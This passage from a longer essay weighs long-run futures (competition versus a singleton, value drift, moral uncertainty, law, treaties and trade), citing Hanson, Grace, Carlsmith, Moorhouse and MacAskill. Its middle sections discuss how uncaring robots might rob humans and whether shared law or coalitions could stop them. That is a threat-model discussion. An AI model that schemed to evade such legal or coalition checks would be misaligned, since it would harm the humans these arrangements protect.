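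Our descendants might be delighted with a world that we would find pointless. Philosophers have three main theories of what makes a life go well. One is based only on how experiences feel, another on getting what you want, and a third includes goods such as knowledge, friendship and beauty whether or not anyone wants them. Today, the same things usually improve a life under all three theories, including health, money and education. But the theories could lead to very different conclusions about a being that feels nothing, wants only more money, and gets it.

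Carlsmith told his audience that competition may look fairly good to someone who wants whatever agents exist to get what they want, though such a person might have to count the satisfaction of sadists too. A listener suggested that a highly competitive world might contain valuable things nobody has thought of yet. Carlsmith found this hard to estimate, but guessed that any specific good thing is unlikely to arise by accident. His reply is persuasive about humour or music, but less so about knowledge, which almost any ambitious agent needs. If knowledge is good in itself, a future full of agents who want it only as a tool will still contain a lot of it, although less than if they valued it for its own sake.

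Fractions can mislead. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best sounds barren, but might be far better than the world today. He also separates "humanity forever" views from views more open to changes in values. The scale depends on which gambles a person would accept, so anyone who would refuse to risk a happy, modest future for a slightly better than 1 in 100,000 chance of the best one values that modest future at more than 0.00001 and should enter a higher number for C.

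Population size can reverse the ranking of two futures. Suppose competition would produce 1,000 trillion ems whose lives are barely worth living, at a welfare of 1 each, while a singleton would restrict copying and support 10 trillion people at a welfare of 50. Total welfare is 1,000 trillion for the ems and 500 trillion for the people, so on the total view the ems' future is twice as good. Critical-level views count only the welfare in each life above some threshold and subtract any shortfall. With a threshold of 5, the ems' future scores minus 4,000 trillion and the singleton's scores 450 trillion. The disagreement is sharper for copies that exist only for a day's work, since even a happy day may fall below the threshold for a whole life.

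Someone unsure which of these views is right could average them, but Moorhouse and MacAskill show that much depends on the method. They compare a cautious option with an ambitious one. The cautious option offers a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious option offers a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. The choice resembles the one between tolerable competition and a powerful singleton.

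Moorhouse and MacAskill divide belief equally among three views, one of which holds that the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. If every view gives the same weight to the gap between extinction and the best future, that one view determines the result, and the ambitious option comes out far worse than extinction. A method that equalises how widely each view's scores vary makes the options nearly equal. A third method, which matches the views pair by pair on the judgements they share, makes the ambitious option much better. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no strong conclusion from this. Because the result depends on the method, two people with the same moral doubts could reasonably disagree about whether to choose the ambitious option.

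### Hitting a narrow target

If nearly everyone would reach the right moral view after enough thought, and then act on it, who was in charge would hardly matter. Even a dictator would have a good chance of creating an excellent future, and p would be high. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* reports that a surprising number of people who read early drafts believed this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill do not. People today agree mostly about things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth, and they also have strong reasons to conform. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

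People have not reflected very much yet, so the fact that their values are similar now is little evidence that they would remain similar after much more reflection. Even if there are moral truths, people may find them too strange to act on, and without such truths it is hard to see why everyone's reflection would lead to the same precise answer.

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in a minority that finds the right view and trades with everyone else. This is a reason to keep power spread out, because a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone from that minority. Selection might even help, since people who care about the distant future tend to save more and could come to own a larger share of the world over time. But patient savers may only want to build more monuments to themselves, and others may claim most of space before the savers have built up much wealth. Wealth alone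 doesn't seem to make people generous either. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their fortunes could earn.

In 2022 MacAskill thought that, if humanity survived, the future would on average achieve less than 1 per cent of its potential. The arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and he later settled on 5 to 10. If C were 5 to 10 per cent and B were 0, the break-even p would be between 0.10 and 0.15. But his estimate covers every way humanity might survive, including under singletons, so it isn't an estimate of C. C is lower than his figure if singletons usually do better than average, and higher if they usually do worse.

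The commenter on Carlsmith's talk was more hopeful, estimating that space probably favours defenders and that leaving "locusts" unrestrained would therefore lose only about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. If locusts were the only danger, C would be 0.8, and control would need at least an 85 per cent chance of going well. However, the estimate covers only that danger and assumes that good values hold nearly everything at the start. If the people who would use space well began with only half of it, the same odds would make C 0.4 on the proportional view, and the break-even p would be 0.45.

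Strong defences would protect bad settlements too. Another commenter on *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* pointed out that if defenders always won, nobody could fight a just war to free the victims of a cruel colony. If even a little misery would be ruinous, easy defence could make the competitive future worse. Colonisation would also make such mistakes hard to undo, which was Shulman's reason for wanting a singleton that could dissolve itself.

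### Relying on law

Some arrangements might make a competitive future better without putting anyone in charge of its values, and Hanson favours law. When he asked his students what sort of robots they would want in the future, most preferred weak, stupid, short-lived ones that were easy to kill. Experts he met at a workshop would accept powerful robots but insisted on giving them the right values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson argues that both groups overlooked what matters most, which is whether robots and humans share the same law. Someone choosing a country to retire to would look for friends, low prices and safety from theft, and would not survey the inhabitants' values. Like retirees, humans among vastly more capable robots would have little to sell, but they could live comfortably on their property if the robots used the same law with humans as among themselves.

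Katja Grace had doubted that powerful robots would obey such a law, but partly changed her mind in *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*. In her account, law works because a large group with most of the power commits to helping whoever is attacked. A robot that wants to rob the humans would have to recruit a majority of that group without anyone reporting it. Each recruit would also have reason to fear being the next victim, as Hanson argued in Quillette. So even robots that care nothing for people would have a selfish reason to protect them.

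This protection fails if one agent is stronger than all the others combined. It is also weaker if three agents together hold most of the power than if a majority requires millions. Grace also worries about an obvious line between the victims and everyone else. If society consists of "humans" and "robots", each robot can guess which side the others will take, and robbing the humans looks like an exception that nobody has to repeat. She would prefer a great variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, all living under the same laws. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson similarly wants ems to trade, borrow and lend through ordinary institutions, and warns against singling them out for heavy taxes or treating them as property.

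Hanson admits that everyone else could always agree to break the law and enslave or exterminate a small group, as people could do to retirees today. Such agreements may be hard to organise, but the law has to hold for a long time. A 1 in 1,000 chance of such an agreement each year becomes a chance of about 63 per cent over a thousand years. If robots think and act much faster than people, a great deal of political history could happen within one human lifetime.

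This kind of law would do little to stop value drift. It would let people who dislike the change keep their lives and property, which may be enough for someone who thinks value levels off as resources grow. On the proportional view, the law protects only the share of the universe owned by people with good values. One reader asked Hanson about robots that wanted to turn everything into paperclips. His law would let them do that with their own property.

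Enforcing the law everywhere would take a coalition stronger than any group of lawbreakers. Today's national legal systems fall well short of a singleton in Bostrom's sense. A worldwide coalition that could reliably defeat any defector might qualify, since its property law would also settle who holds which territory, as his definition requires. Humans would be safest under such a coalition, so making the law more dependable also makes it more like a singleton. The reader who asked about paperclips also thought that the law would need effective ways to prevent centralised power. These would guard against tyranny, but the law would still need enough combined force to protect the weak.

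### Paying descendants to stay loyal

Older generations could also pay younger ones to preserve specific loyalties. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson prefers this to an ideal described by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which people could prove that AI systems would always keep certain benign values and pass them on to every system they created. Hanson objects to the strict controls that even attempting such a proof would require, and he thinks enforceable contracts between generations would be easier and safer.

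Contracts that pay people to maintain a practice could slow the loss of particular values without restricting anyone who declined the money. A fund that owned 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and grew as fast as the economy, could keep paying a community to compose music or raise children in a traditional way. This would require a legal system that outlives the fund's founders, but not a singleton. However, the fund's managers could check only behaviour. After several generations the musicians might play solely for the fee, although children who grow up with music may also come to love it.

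Later rulers can break such promises too. Wealthy people in medieval England left endowments to pay priests to say masses for their souls. In 1547, after the Reformation, Parliament abolished these foundations and the Crown took their property. A stronger legal order might have preserved them longer, but it would also have had to resist a change of religion.

### Treaties against particular races

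When competitors all lose by racing, they have a shared reason to stop. They could sign a treaty that delays colonisation or limits how much of a galaxy anyone may burn to reach the next one. This would prevent the value drift the race causes, such as people who care only about speed gradually replacing patient settlers. Values could still change through fashion, argument or competition at home.

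The power needed to enforce a treaty depends on what happens when someone breaks it. If ten states each have a 99 per cent chance of honouring an agreement for a century, the chance that all of them do is about 90 per cent. For a hundred independent colonies, it is 37 per cent. In an ordinary arms race, the others can respond to a violation by building more weapons, so one violation need not be disastrous. But a fleet of locusts that leaves early may be impossible to catch. Preventing an early departure requires inspectors who can go everywhere and enough force to stop people who never signed the treaty.

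A treaty that nobody could escape, backed by enough force to defeat anyone who tried, would probably count as a singleton, but a few states that inspect one another's rockets would not. A questioner asked Carlsmith whether the world could allow every set of values except those of locusts. He agreed that a short list of banned values would make the problem much easier, but thought other dangerous competitors would also need attention. Another questioner observed that real agents would become locusts gradually. A ban might catch someone who openly wanted to consume galaxies but miss a company that reinvested a little more of its profits every year until it did nothing else.

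Mark Miller, a computer scientist who spoke alongside Hanson at the seminar *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, described another obstacle. Two sides may both prefer some distant arrangement to the present one, but partway there one of them may have gained enough to lose interest in going further. Contracts, escrow and reputation can help them move together. For example, two powers might each give half their long-range probes to a third party to hold until both had dismantled the rest. Hanson said at the same seminar that relying on norms and laws is probably more robust than trying to keep values from changing.

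### Trading across different values

People who want different things may be able to share the future without agreeing about it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a case in which most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority want as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, which would give each side nearly everything it wants.

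The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* works through a smaller case, in which deep ecologists want to leave nature alone and animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. If they fight for control, each side can expect a result worth 50. But both sides can have 60 for certain if the welfarists use only the methods that disturb nature less.

Trade could make drift less harmful, though it would not prevent any. A group whose values had become rare could still buy what it cared about if it had something to sell and the others did not want exactly the same resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in a hundred had the right altruistic values, such people might make up about one in ten of those who want ever more resources. People who did not want ever more would be satisfied with relatively little and might sell the distant galaxies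 cheaply.

Bargains are harder between people who each want everything used for one exact purpose. Followers of two different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, since a temple might stand in a forest but cannot serve both gods. If value is proportional to resources on the right view, and people with rival views also want every galaxy, C may be little more than the share of resources that holders of the right view bring to the negotiation. Bargains may also get harder over time, because people who have grown immensely rich may have already satisfied their simpler wants.

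Threats could do more damage than failed bargains. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal lover hands over a galaxy. If people carry out even a small fraction of such threats, the suffering may offset much of the good that trade achieves, particularly on views that weigh bad things more heavily than good ones. Trade therefore needs a ban on extortion as well as secure contracts. Enforcing that ban in every star system might require a singleton, even though ordinary trade doesn't. Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure whether rival groups would agree to a legal system that could prevent such threats, or whether it would be stable.

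### A central authority with few rules

People could give a central authority the power to enforce only a few such rules. It might ban extortion, slavery and the creation of locusts, while letting people come to value whatever they liked. Such an authority would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even if people rarely noticed it. It would prevent the drift that comes from conquest or from competitive races it had banned, but it would not stop a peaceful population from losing interest in joy.

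The authority would need as much power as a more ambitious singleton, because it must be able to defeat any coalition that breaks its rules. Giving it a short list of duties does not limit what it could do if somebody captured it, so B may be just as low as for a singleton that tries to manage everyone's values. But p may be higher with a short list, because outsiders can check whether an AI enforces a ban on slavery more easily than whether it understands everything humanity cares about, and people who disagree about the ideal future may still agree on the ban.

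A commenter under *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* thought that people with very different values could agree on a lasting social contract. The commenter considered thousands of years of failed governments a short record, and argued that later governments will have technology that past ones lacked. The commenter also expected most future minds to live in virtual worlds that run on shared physical machines. An attack on those machines would threaten all of them, so they would have a strong common interest in secure government, whatever else they wanted.

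The inequality shows how a modest singleton could be a better choice than an ambitious one even though it permits more drift. Suppose the ambitious singleton has a 60 per cent chance of creating a future worth 1, and the modest one has a 90 per cent chance of creating a future worth 0.7. If failure is worth −0.5 and attempting either reduces its expected worth by 0.05, the ambitious singleton has an expected worth of 0.35 and the modest one 0.53. Competition under ordinary law would be better than both if it were worth 0.6. If the modest singleton's shorter list of rules did not improve its odds, so that it also had a 60 per cent chance of success, its expected worth would fall to 0.17.
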